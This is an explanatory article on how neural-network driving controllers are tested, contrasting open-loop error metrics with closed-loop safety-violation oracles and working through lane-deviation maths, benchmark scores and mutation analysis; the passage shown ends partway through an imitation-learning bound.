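# Safety violations in closed-loop driving as a test criterion for neural network controllers

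## Neural network driving controllers and the two ways of testing them

Neural network driving controllers are programs that turn camera images or other sensor data into steering commands or a path for a car to follow. Engineers test them in two ways. In an open-loop test, they feed the controller recorded frames and compare each output with a reference, usually the steering angle a human driver chose at that moment. In a closed-loop test, the controller's outputs move a car, usually a simulated one, and the engineers watch for safety violations, which are events such as lane departures and collisions that break a stated safety requirement. Safety violations are an attractive test criterion because avoiding them is a driving system's main task.

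Software engineers also call open-loop testing offline or model-level testing, and closed-loop testing online or system-level testing. The two can give opposite results for the same network, and much of the research on the subject is about how often and why this happens.

### From camera frame to steering angle

The standard example of a controller comes from the chip company NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to map the picture from one front-facing camera directly to a steering command. To collect training data, they filmed the road with three cameras behind the windshield while people drove, and recorded the driver's steering angle from the car's internal data network. They had about 72 hours of driving by late March 2016 and kept only the stretches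 in which the driver stayed in a lane. For each frame, the network output a steering command, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the squared difference between that command and the driver's. The steering angle was the only training signal, as nobody labelled lane markings or road edges.

Engineers call this design end-to-end because one network covers everything between the camera and the steering wheel. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the more usual arrangement, which has separate modules for sensing, perception, planning and control.

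Imitation learning means learning from a driver's example. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, copies the recorded action for each recorded input. The driver who supplies the examples is called the expert, and can be a person or a simulator autopilot with privileged access to the exact position of everything on the road. Ten years after the NVIDIA network, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists imitation as the dominant source of training signal.

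Behavior cloning has a weakness that also matters for testing. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of training methods, says the weakness arises because the network trains on separate samples, but on the road each of its actions influences the camera's next images. Bojarski's team had to deal with this from the start. A network trained only on human driving lets the car drift slowly off the road, since competent drivers provide few examples of getting back from the edge of a lane. The team therefore added images of the road from shifted and rotated positions, some from the side cameras and some computed, and labelled each with the steering that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds.

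Two other kinds of network appear in the literature on driving tests, and they make different kinds of error. One is the lane detector, which only finds the lane lines in the image. A conventional controller then works out the steering. This can be a PID controller, which corrects the car according to the size, build-up and rate of change of its deviation. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) described this arrangement as the industry standard for automated lane centering, the driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The detector's error in each frame is a misplaced line in the image, and its effect on the steering depends on the controller.

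A planner outputs a path, usually as a series of waypoints for the car to pass through, and again a conventional controller does the steering. Its per-frame error is a distance between the planned positions and the expert's. Most current research networks are planners. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, note that vision-based planners now generally produce waypoints, where earlier work predicted steering values. Guan and colleagues attribute the shift partly to convenience, because software can check a path for collisions or for leaving the drivable area before the car moves, which is hard to do with a steering value alone. A drawback is that a good tracking controller can hide a poor planner's weaknesses. The steering network is the simplest of the three to follow through a test, because its output goes straight to the wheels.

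### An open-loop test

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three public steering networks on data from a 2016 competition run by the online school Udacity. The test set is a dashboard video of 5,614 frames at 20 frames per second, a little under five minutes of driving, with the human driver's steering angle attached to every frame. The tester gives the network the frames in order, collects one predicted angle per frame, and calculates its difference from the driver's angle. The network's predictions don't affect later frames because the video is already recorded.

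Two formulas condense the per-frame errors into a single number. With $\theta_i$ for the reference angle at frame $i$, $\hat\theta_i$ for the network's prediction and $n$ for the number of frames, the mean absolute error is

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_i-\hat\theta_i\right|$$

and the root mean square error is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i\right)^2}.$$

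Squaring gives large errors more weight. Over ten frames, a network that misses by 1° on each frame has an MAE and an RMSE of 1°. A network that is exactly right on nine frames and misses by 10° on the last also has an MAE of 1°, but its RMSE is about 3.2°.

The three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, had MAEs of 0.034, 0.055 and 0.039 on a scale where 1 stands for 25°, or roughly 0.9°, 1.4° and 1.0°. Their RMSEs were 0.049, 0.092 and 0.058. Chauffeur has the largest gap between the two measures, which suggests that more of its error comes from large individual misses. Ul Haq and colleagues mostly report MAE because it converts directly into degrees of steering.

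Testers set an error limit to decide whether the network passes or fails. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) defines a failure as a driving sequence on which the network's MAE reaches a threshold, which engineers choose from their knowledge of the road and the conditions.

Neither formula accounts for the direction or order of errors, although a car that steers slightly left for two seconds ends up in a different place from one that wavers. The reference is also imperfect. The Udacity driver's steering angle fluctuates even on straight road, as people's steering does, so the formulas would count errors against a network that held the wheel perfectly still there.

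### Closing the loop

In a closed-loop test there is no finished recording. The test runs in a cycle:

1. The simulator draws the view from the car's camera at its present position.
2. The network computes a steering angle from that image.
3. A vehicle model, a set of equations for how a car responds to its controls, moves the car forward by one time step.
4. The simulator draws the view from the new position, and the cycle starts again.

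A scenario is one specified combination of road, weather, traffic and starting state. If it lasts $T$ seconds with time steps of $t_\delta$ seconds, it takes $\lfloor T/t_\delta \rfloor$ such cycles. At 20 steps per second, 30 seconds of driving takes 600 cycles, and each cycle after the first depends on all the earlier steering.

The cycle can also run on recorded video instead of an artificial world. Bojarski and colleagues shifted and rotated each recorded frame to approximate what the camera would have shown if the network had been steering, and put the virtual car back on course whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. They treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. Goff et al. (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, still use reprojected video as one of two simulators for training a driving policy. The other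 is a learned model that generates the scene.

A feedback loop exists only if the network's output affects the car's motion. For example, Ul Haq and colleagues consider open-loop testing sufficient for a network that only warns the driver.

Once the network steers the car, the tester no longer has reference angles for comparison. Any software test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether the program behaved correctly. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines the oracle problem as the situation in which no such rule exists or applying it is infeasible. In an open-loop test, the human driver's angle serves as the oracle. But if the human drove down the middle of the lane and the network has brought the car 40 centimetres to the left of it, the recording contains neither an image nor a human steering angle from that position. Stocco and colleagues conclude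 that per-frame errors in closed loop are "not only less meaningful but also uncomputable".

A tester can always invent a reference steering angle, as Bojarski's team did for its training images with the two-second rule. In a simulator, a privileged autopilot could in principle propose an angle for any position. But returning to the lane centre in four seconds may be just as safe as returning in two, and it requires different steering. Scoring the network against either rule would therefore measure its agreement with that rule rather than its safety.

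A tester can judge the controller by the car's behaviour, which is observable wherever the car is. For a lane-keeping network, Ul Haq and colleagues measured the car's greatest distance from the lane centre over the whole drive. Other tests count collisions. Somebody still has to decide how far from the centre is too far, but they can base that decision on roads and cars, and they don't need a record of how an expert would have steered.

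### What a simulator supplies and what it costs

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a typical set-up as a simulator, a generator that produces the starting states, and an oracle that gives a verdict on the resulting drive. Each starting state must allow at least one safe way to drive, because otherwise a crash would not be evidence against the controller.

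The simulator contains models of vehicles (including their cameras, sensors and actuators), pedestrians, roads and weather. Ul Haq and colleagues used PreScan, a commercial simulator; CARLA is a widely used open-source one. The team described each scenario by 32 values, such as road type, speed, weather and the presence of buildings. They used constraints to exclude combinations that make no sense, for instance by limiting speed on steep curves to 20 km/h. The scenarios included rain, snow and fog, whereas the Udacity test video has only sunshine. A simulator also gives the car's exact position at every step, so the oracle can run without human help. On a real road, the sensor data may not be enough, and a person may have to judge instead.

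Testing a controller in simulation is safer than testing it on a real road, where a failure may hurt someone. Road tests are also hard to reproduce, according to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), and they cost more. *FaultGene* (2026) puts the equipment for a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the driving software runs on a real onboard computer but the road is simulated, at under $5,000. A test car costs more than $50,000 before insurance, maintenance and safety staff.

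Simulated driving is less realistic than real driving. The other cars usually follow algorithms that may make them behave oddly. The alternative is to replay recorded traffic, as the benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) does, but then the other cars cannot react to the car under test. The camera images also look artificial, although newer tools such as NVIDIA's OmniDreams use a neural network to generate photorealistic views while the controller drives. A simulator can also pause while the controller computes, whereas a real car would keep moving. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a vision-language model to a driving planner to get the car out of blocked situations, and the simulation pauses for the roughly four seconds each request to that model takes.

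Simulation takes fewer resources than road testing, but it is still slow. On a desktop computer with a strong graphics card, one scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20–30 minutes. Their study covered just over 700 scenarios and needed about 350 hours of simulation, which is more than two weeks of continuous running. Their 32 values allow more than $2^{32}$ combinations, so testing them all was impossible. They also had to exclude some public networks whose inputs and outputs did not fit the simulator. Testing on recorded frames rarely causes this problem to the same degree.

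Five years later, closed-loop testing was still slow. *AutoAgent0* reports that a planner without the language model took 51.6 hours to run 200 routes in CARLA, with a median of just under ten minutes per route and about 15 seconds of computing for each simulated second. The planning network alone needed a median of 0.4 seconds per call, so a faster simulator would remove only part of the running time.

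Open-loop tests avoid nearly all of this work, and developers already run them straight after training. A good result would save a great deal of time if it made the closed-loop test unnecessary, or at least showed which scenarios to skip, but Stocco and colleagues give reasons to doubt both good and bad open-loop results. Small errors can accumulate, and the vehicle as a whole can compensate for some of the network's large errors. Aich and colleagues describe a further problem for planners. On a motorway, a path that departs from the human driver's by a given distance has the same error whether it departs to the left or to the right, even if only one of those two lanes has a car in it.

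An open-loop test can therefore mislead in two ways. It can miss a violation, when the per-frame error is low but the car leaves its lane or hits something, or it can give a false alarm, when the error is high but the car drives safely. The test's reliability depends on how often each of these happens and under what conditions.

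## How a lane departure or collision becomes a test verdict

A tester must define a violation before counting missed violations and false alarms. The simulator only produces a trace, which records the positions of the car and everything around it at each time step. The test oracle turns that trace into a pass or a fail, so two testers with the same trace can reach opposite verdicts if they use different oracles.

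### Measuring how far the car strayed

For lane keeping, the tester needs the car's positions and the line down the middle of the lane, which a simulator can store as a chain of waypoints. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, took the lateral deviation to be the distance from the centre of the car to the line joining two consecutive waypoints. If the waypoints are $a$ and $b$ and the car is at $p$ in time step $j$, the deviation is

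$$d_j = \frac{\left|(b_x-a_x)(p_y-a_y)-(b_y-a_y)(p_x-a_x)\right|}{\sqrt{(b_x-a_x)^2+(b_y-a_y)^2}}.$$

On a straight lane that runs along the x-axis, this is simply the car's y-coordinate without its sign.

Ul Haq and colleagues reduced a whole drive to its largest deviation, which they call the maximum distance from the centre of the lane (MDCL). They capped it at 1.5 metres, because a car that far out has already left its lane, and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1:

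$$\mathrm{MDCL} = \frac{\min\left(\max_j d_j,\; 1.5\right)}{1.5}.$$

A drive fails if its MDCL is 0.7 or more, which works out at 1.05 metres.

Suppose a trace gives deviations of 0.10, 0.35, 0.80, 1.20 and 0.60 metres. The largest is 1.20, so the MDCL is 0.8 and the car fails, even though it was returning to the centre when the test ended. If the largest deviation were 0.90 metres, the car would score 0.6 and pass. A car that ends up four metres from the centre scores 1, the same as one that strayed by 1.5 metres.

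The maximum doesn't measure how long the car was off centre. A car that drifts 1.2 metres out for half a second gets the same score as one that stays that far out for the whole route. The maximum also never falls during a drive, so a longer road gives the car more chances to fail. Two of Ul Haq and colleagues' drives, with scores of 0.667 and 0.695, passed only because the road was short. The second was less than a centimetre inside the limit.

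### Where to set the limit

Stocco and colleagues say that a limit can come from the surroundings, such as the width of the road, from regulations or from a safety requirement. Ul Haq and colleagues relied on expert judgement that a departure of less than about a metre is safe. As a rough check using typical dimensions, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so when it is 1.05 metres off centre its wheels are about 20 centimetres over the line. A lorry 2.5 metres wide would be 55 centimetres over the line at the same distance off centre. A tester who changes the vehicle or the lane should therefore set the limit again.

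The team also used the one-metre limit to set a matching threshold for the open-loop test. Assuming a speed of 30 km/h and 2.7 seconds of drifting, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time, they calculated that a steering error of about 2.5° would take the car one metre off centre. A scenario fails the open-loop test when its MAE reaches that angle.

Stocco and colleagues chose a much looser rule for the closed-loop test. Their car fails only when it leaves the track, meaning its centre is more than half the track's width from the middle and half of the car is already outside. They give the 0.7 limit of the earlier work as about 1.5 metres, but 1.5 metres is the cap, so the two rules differ more than their description suggests.

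*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) classifies a test as unsafe if the car drives off the road or into the opposite lane. A rule that only checks for leaving the road would pass a car that wandered into oncoming traffic on a two-lane road. Jahangirova and colleagues use the strictest definition, counting a line crossing whenever any wheel touches a lane marking, except during a lane change.

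If the same car strays 95 centimetres towards the edge of the road in its 3.5-metre lane, it fails under the wheel rule and passes under the others. At 1.2 metres it also fails under the 0.7 limit, but it still passes under the looser rule because its centre is 55 centimetres inside the edge. Under a stricter rule, the same drives contain more violations that an open-loop test could miss. The 2020–2021 experiments that ran the same scenarios in both open and closed loop used the 0.7 limit, so their counts depend on it.

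### Collisions, near misses and fault

The simplest collision oracle checks for contact between the car and anything else. Few people would dispute its verdict, but it doesn't detect near misses. For those, a tester can record the smallest distance to another road user or the time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed. For one car following another, this is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 10, the time to collision is four seconds.

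A short distance between two cars doesn't always mean a short time to collision. Two cars travelling a couple of metres apart at the same speed on a motorway have an infinite time to collision until the one in front brakes. Connected Places Catapult's *Implementing and evaluating safety metrics for CAVs*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, describes collisions and time to collision as inadequate safety measures on their own.

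A collision may also be someone else's fault. This matters most with replayed traffic, which cannot react. If the controller brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may run into it. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how nuPlan, a benchmark that starts its simulations from 1,282 hours of recorded city driving, addresses this. It counts only collisions that are the controller's fault, and it can replace the recorded cars with ones that follow a simple formula for keeping their distance, which reduces what the team calls "false collisions". Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording because the team found their behaviour too hard to model, so a pedestrian can still walk into a stopped car.

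Whether the controller was at fault is a separate question from whether it could have avoided the collision, and the answer to the second depends on how far back the tester looks. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. With hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop, even if the controller reacts instantly. No controller could stop in time, so the crash is poor evidence against the one under test. At 30 km/h, however, the car would have needed less than 4.5 metres. If the test starts a few seconds earlier, a controller that slows down beside parked vans avoids the collision, and one that doesn't is open to criticism.

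Besides choosing starting states from which a violation is avoidable, testers can compare the controller with a human driver after the drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark for planners that uses safety checks from closed-loop testing. The extended version of NAVSIM's score does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. This makes sense when, for example, both cross a line to get round a parked van. It is a weaker way to tell whether a violation was avoidable, because a human driver's violation doesn't prove that there was no safe alternative.

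### Graded measures for searching, yes-or-no rules for judging

A safety requirement, such as not leaving the lane or hitting anything, is usually either met or violated. That verdict gives little help to a tester looking for failures. Suppose two scenarios pass, with largest deviations of 0.2 and 1.0 metres. Both get the same verdict, but the deviations show that a slightly sharper bend in the second scenario might make the car fail. A search program can use that difference to decide which scenario to alter next.

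*DriveFuzz* (2022) applies the idea to whole driving systems. Its driving-quality score counts hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turns and skids in which the car turns more or less sharply than it is steered, and includes the smallest distance to other road users. The developers took the idea partly from car insurers, some of which set premiums by counting hard braking and similar events. They chose driving quality because code coverage, the usual guide in software testing, quickly stopped rising whatever the test did.

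A poor quality score isn't a violation in itself. A car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing, and a search that reported every hard stop as a failure would produce many false reports. It makes more sense to use the graded measure to guide the search and the yes-or-no rule to determine what to report. The MDCL serves both purposes up to 1.5 metres, where it is capped, so all drives that would exceed that limit get the same value.

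### The driving score in CARLA and Bench2Drive

Benchmarks that compare many planners often combine safety with progress in one number. Bench2Drive runs each planner on 220 short routes in CARLA, with 44 kinds of traffic situation. Wang and colleagues give its driving score as

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RC}_i \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ij},$$

where $n$ is the number of routes, $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, $m_i$ is its number of infractions on that route and $p_{ij}$ is the penalty factor for each one. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. Under the CARLA v2 protocol, each infraction for driving too slowly also has a factor of 0.70.

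| What happens on the route | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The car finishes but hits one vehicle | 100 × 0.60 | 60 |
| The car stops for good at 60% of the route, with no infraction | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| The car finishes but hits a pedestrian | 100 × 0.50 | 50 |
| The car finishes but drives too slowly twice | 100 × 0.70 × 0.70 | 49 |

A planner can therefore score 60 with a collision or with no infractions, and two penalties for slow driving lower the score more than hitting a pedestrian does. The score is a reasonable summary of how well a planner gets through its routes, but it doesn't show how many safety violations occurred.

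Bench2Drive's own protocol moves slow driving into a separate efficiency measure and relaxes the time limit. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the CARLA v2 protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

The benchmark also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without any infraction. This is closer to a pass-or-fail verdict, although a car that stops safely halfway also fails. The two measures can rank planners differently. In the results Wang and colleagues collected, SparseDriveV2 has a higher driving score than DiffRefiner (89.15 against 87.10) but a lower success rate (70.0% against 71.4%).

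nuPlan treats collisions more severely. It takes a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, then multiplies it by several factors, one of which is 0, 0.5 or 1 for at-fault collisions. An at-fault collision can therefore cut the score for a scenario to nothing, where Bench2Drive would take off 40% or 50%. Neither penalty follows from a measurement of harm. They are judgements about how much a crash should count, and they affect which planner comes out ahead. Researchers who presented a poster at ICSE (2020), a software engineering conference, wrote three existing types of oracle in one common language and found that the same driving systems could rank very differently.

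### Verdicts compared with people's judgements

One way to check an oracle is to have people rate the same drives. Jahangirova and colleagues collected 126 measures of driving quality from research on human drivers, such as studies of drowsiness and distraction, and kept 26 that suited the Udacity simulator, which has a single car and no traffic. They then recorded drives by DAVE-2, the NVIDIA steering network, and by deliberately damaged versions of it. Sixty-three people watched clips of 10 to 15 seconds and rated the driving from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent).

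Across 96 clips from three tracks, the average lateral deviation correlated most strongly with people's ratings (−0.64), with cars further from the centre tending to get lower ratings. The correlation was −0.54 for the number of line crossings and −0.47 for the largest deviation. On the track with the narrowest bends, the largest deviation had almost no relation to the ratings (−0.07). A likely reason is that people judge the whole clip, whereas the largest deviation reflects only its worst moment. This is some evidence against using the largest deviation to measure driving quality, but weaker evidence against using it to test safety, since one bad moment can be enough for a crash.

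Of the 26 measures, 25 also had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on at least one track. Testing on three tracks makes this less impressive, because at the study's 5% level, a measure unrelated to the ratings would have about a 14% chance of reaching significance on at least one of them. The raters' agreement with each other was also only fair.

In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people, 37 of them from computer science, to rate the safety of simulated drives instead of their quality, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The participants watched drives in CARLA and in BeamNG.tech, a simulator that models how cars deform in a crash. They saw some on a screen and others through a virtual-reality headset. The simulators' own driving software controlled the car, so the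 study tested the oracle rather than a neural network. The oracle failed a drive if the car left its lane.

People rated the failing drives as less safe, and the difference was highly significant, but the ratings overlapped considerably. The effect size of 0.34 means that a randomly chosen safety rating of a failing drive is higher than one of a passing drive about a third of the time, counting ties as half. Because each person rated many drives, the ratings are not all independent, and the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty of the result.

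Obstacles explain some of the mismatch between the lane oracle's verdicts and people's safety ratings. The oracle gives the same fail whether the car runs over grass or into an obstacle. People rated drives that left the lane much lower when there were obstacles on the road, but obstacles made no significant difference to their ratings of drives that stayed in the lane. One participant called a drive across the grass unsafe but not very unsafe, because nothing there posed a threat.

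Participants also reported feeling safer when they could adjust the car's speed from a keyboard, even though the software still did the steering. People's sense of safety therefore depends on more than the controller, which makes it an imperfect standard for judging an oracle.

The paper's two clearest examples against the lane oracle don't depend on ratings. In one, the car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid roadside posts at 50 km/h, and in the other it drives through a red light. Both runs pass because the car stays in its lane. A tester can add a rule for red lights, as Bench2Drive does, but someone has to think of each such rule in advance.

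### Verdicts tested on deliberately damaged networks

Another way to check the oracle is to damage a working network on purpose and see whether the oracle gives it a failing verdict. Software engineers call this mutation analysis, and they call the damaged versions mutants. Jahangirova and colleagues used two automatic tools to make 50 mutants of DAVE-2 and 50 of Chauffeur, then drove all 100 around one track.

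Of the 100 mutants, 39 crashed or crossed a line, and the team set them aside. The other 61 finished without doing either, so an oracle that checked only for those two events would have passed them all. The 39% is not a detection rate, because the team had already tuned some of the faults to avoid mutants that crash.

The team then built finer oracles for these 61 mutants. From the measures in their rating study, they took up to ten, starting with the variation in braking and the largest lateral deviation. For each measure, they set a limit at the worst value that the undamaged DAVE-2 reached on any stretch of the track, so that this network could never raise an alarm. They also tried tighter limits, which caused false alarms on one to three stretches but could catch more mutants. Finally, they applied the limits to Chauffeur, which had played no part in setting them. Some of the results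 were:

| Measures in the oracle | Stretches with false alarms allowed for DAVE-2 | Stretches with false alarms for undamaged Chauffeur | Chauffeur mutants caught, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 33 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 7 | 0 | 11 | 33 |

The two measures in the third row catch every mutant, but they would also fail the undamaged network, Chauffeur. The team counted a mutant as caught if it raised an alarm on a single stretch of track, and Chauffeur raised false alarms on two, or 7% of the stretches. The oracle with seven measures is more useful because it raises no false alarms and separates 24 of the 33 mutants (73%) from the original, though even this result rests on one undamaged network and one track. Jahangirova's 2025 keynote, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, presented the same study and its method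 of choosing measures by their agreement with human ratings.

These finer oracles detect worse driving, which may still be safe. A mutant that brakes unevenly may drive worse than the original without violating any safety requirement. It might violate one on a harder road, in which case the test missed the violation because of the road chosen, not because of the oracle. *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) makes the same distinction for software that controls physical equipment, where a low detection rate can come from a poor oracle or from tests that never bring the system into the state where the fault matters.

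*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish faults that only change how a car drives from faults that make it unsafe. The tester puts faults into the messages between a driving system's modules, for example by deleting an obstacle from the perception module's output for one second. If the fault changes the steering or throttle but not the safety outcome, the mutant (the system with the fault) is "weakly killed". If the car breaks a safety constraint that the original system kept, the mutant is "strongly killed". Shin would keep adding scenarios until every fault that affects the controls has caused a violation in at least one scenario.

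No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and small differences between repeated simulations would make weak kills hard to identify. Its target may also be too demanding. A fault that shifts the steering by a hundredth of a degree changes the controls but may not make the car crash in any scenario. Shin would choose faults from an analysis of the system's hazards, which should exclude the most trivial ones, but the rest of the system may always correct even a serious fault.

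## How small steering errors do or do not grow into a lane departure

A lane departure usually results from many steering commands. The steering angle determines how fast the car's heading changes, and the heading determines how fast the car moves sideways. The effect of one wrong angle therefore depends mainly on whether the network steers back in the following frames.

### The same MAE, four metres or eight centimetres

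The bicycle model treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another, and assumes that the tyres don't slip. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $L$ its wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and $\delta$ the angle of the front wheels. The heading $\psi$ relative to the lane and the lateral deviation $y$, with left as positive, then change at the rates

$$\dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi.$$

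Suppose the car has a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and drives along a straight road at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. It starts in the middle of the lane, pointing straight ahead, so the correct steering angle is zero. For 2.7 seconds, the network steers 2.5° too far to the left in every frame.

1. The heading changes by 8.33 / 2.7 × tan 2.5° = 0.135 radians per second, or about 7.7° per second.
2. After 2.7 seconds, the car points 20.8° to the left of the lane.
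3. With a constant steering angle the car follows a circle, whose radius is 2.7 / tan 2.5° = 61.8 metres. It has moved sideways by 61.8 × (1 − cos 20.8°), which is about 4 metres.

At 20 frames per second, each frame lasts 0.05 seconds. If the error keeps its size but changes sign every frame, the first frame turns the car 0.39° to the left, the second turns it straight again, and so on for 54 frames. The heading swings between 0° and 0.39°, with an average of 0.19°, or 0.0034 radians. Over 22.5 metres, the car therefore moves 22.5 × 0.0034 metres, or about 8 centimetres, to the left.

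Other patterns fall between these two:

| Sign of the 2.5° error | Sideways movement after 2.7 seconds |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 4.0 m |
| Changes every nine frames | 0.68 m |
| Random in each frame | typically about 0.64 m, to either side |
| Changes every frame | 0.08 m |

The MAE and the RMSE are both 2.5° in every row, so neither distinguishes a car that ends up outside its lane from one that barely moves sideways. The mean signed error would distinguish the first row from the last. A constant error, or bias, affects the car's position far more than errors that cancel out.

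The open-loop threshold that Ul Haq and colleagues used is based on the same speed, time and angle, but on a drift of one metre instead of four. Their figure matches a 2.5° error in heading, since a car that travels 22.5 metres in a straight line at that angle to the lane drifts 22.5 × tan 2.5° = 0.98 metres. In the bicycle model, a constant error of only about 0.6° at the front wheels takes the car a metre off centre. An error of 2.5° at the steering wheel, however, moves the car only 27 centimetres if the driver has to turn the steering wheel 15° to turn the front wheels by 1°, a typical ratio.

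### What happens when the network steers back

In the example so far, the network pays no attention to where the car is. A real network sees the lane from a new position in each frame, and may respond. Suppose it steers back by $k$ for every metre of deviation and by $c$ for every degree that the car points away from the lane, on top of a constant error $b$:

$$\delta = b - k\,y - c\,\psi.$$

No such formula exists inside a neural network, but the way its output changes when the view shifts or turns has the same effect. For small angles in radians, the equations combine into

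$$\ddot y + \frac{v\,c}{L}\,\dot y + \frac{v^2 k}{L}\,y = \frac{v^2 b}{L},$$

which also describes a weight on a spring with a constant force pushing it. The response to deviation acts as the spring, and the response to heading acts as the damper.

With $b$ = 2.5° and $k$ = 5° per metre, the steering error and the correction cancel out at a deviation of 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 metres. Without damping, the car never settles there and instead swings between 0 and 1 metre about every four seconds. With damping of $c$ = 1, it approaches 0.5 metres without overshooting and is 45 centimetres out after 2.7 seconds. The steering error remains as large as before, but the deviation stops growing however long the road is.

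This controller would fail Ul Haq and colleagues' open-loop test because its MAE is 2.5° on frames from the middle of the lane. That failure would be a false alarm, because the controller would pass in closed loop with an MDCL of 0.33.

A second controller shows the opposite case. Its constant error is only 0.5°, but it steers back by just 0.25° for each metre it is from the centre. It passes the open-loop test easily, but in closed-loop driving it settles 2 metres from the centre. With the same damping, it takes about 20 seconds to cross the 1.05-metre limit, so a short closed-loop test would miss the violation too.

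Steering corrections can also come too late. With $k$ = 5° per metre and $c$ = 1, the car's swings die out only if the delay between the camera image and the movement of the wheels is less than about 0.4 seconds. With a longer delay, the car is still steering left when it should already be steering right, and its swings grow. At 60 km/h the limit is about 0.2 seconds. A simulator that pauses while the network computes omits part of this delay, so a slow controller could pass the test in simulation but weave from side to side in a real car.

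In the worst case, the network corrects in the wrong direction, for example because it mistakes the edge of the road for the lane line once the car is off centre. If it steers away from the centre by 5° for each metre of deviation, with the same damping, the deviation doubles roughly every 1.1 seconds. A car that starts one centimetre off centre is more than a metre off after about eight seconds.

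Steering errors accumulate into a lane departure when the correction is missing, too weak, late or wrong. A sound correction limits even a fairly large constant error to a small constant offset.

### Why a good driver's frames barely test the correction

An open-loop test on ordinary recordings is a poor way to estimate $k$, because the expert driver is rarely far from the centre of the lane. If the driver stays within 10 centimetres of the centre, a correction of 5° per metre is never more than 0.5°, so a network that makes no correction would differ from a sound one by at most 0.5° in any frame. The three Udacity networks had MAEs of roughly 0.9° to 1.4°, which is large enough to hide that difference.

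The calculation works for any recording. If the driver's position has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around the centre, a network whose correction is wrong by $\Delta k$ has a root mean square error (RMSE) of $|\Delta k|\,\sigma$ from that cause. An RMSE of $e$ is therefore compatible with an error of up to $e/\sigma$ in the correction. With an RMSE of 0.5° and a spread of 10 centimetres, that limit is 5° per metre, enough to cancel the whole correction in the example. With a spread of 50 centimetres, it is only 1° per metre. Frames from off-centre cameras can make an open-loop test more informative because they increase the spread.

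Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, proved a general result of this kind for linear systems, which include the small-angle car model. If the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's states vary in every direction, which for a car includes heading as well as position, then a controller of the same linear form that copies the expert closely enough also keeps the system stable. How closely it must copy the expert depends on the direction in which the expert's states vary least.

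The paper mainly studies the control of hot plasma, where the condition can fail. Xia and colleagues constructed a controller whose only error is a tiny push in a pattern that never occurs while the expert is in control. The error on the expert's states can be arbitrarily small, yet the disturbance grows exponentially. They chose this controller as a counterexample, so the result doesn't show that a trained controller would behave this way.

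### The quadratic bound

Machine-learning researchers call the difference between the states in the training data and those that the network brings about distribution shift. The best-known theorem about its cost comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the network's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

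$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

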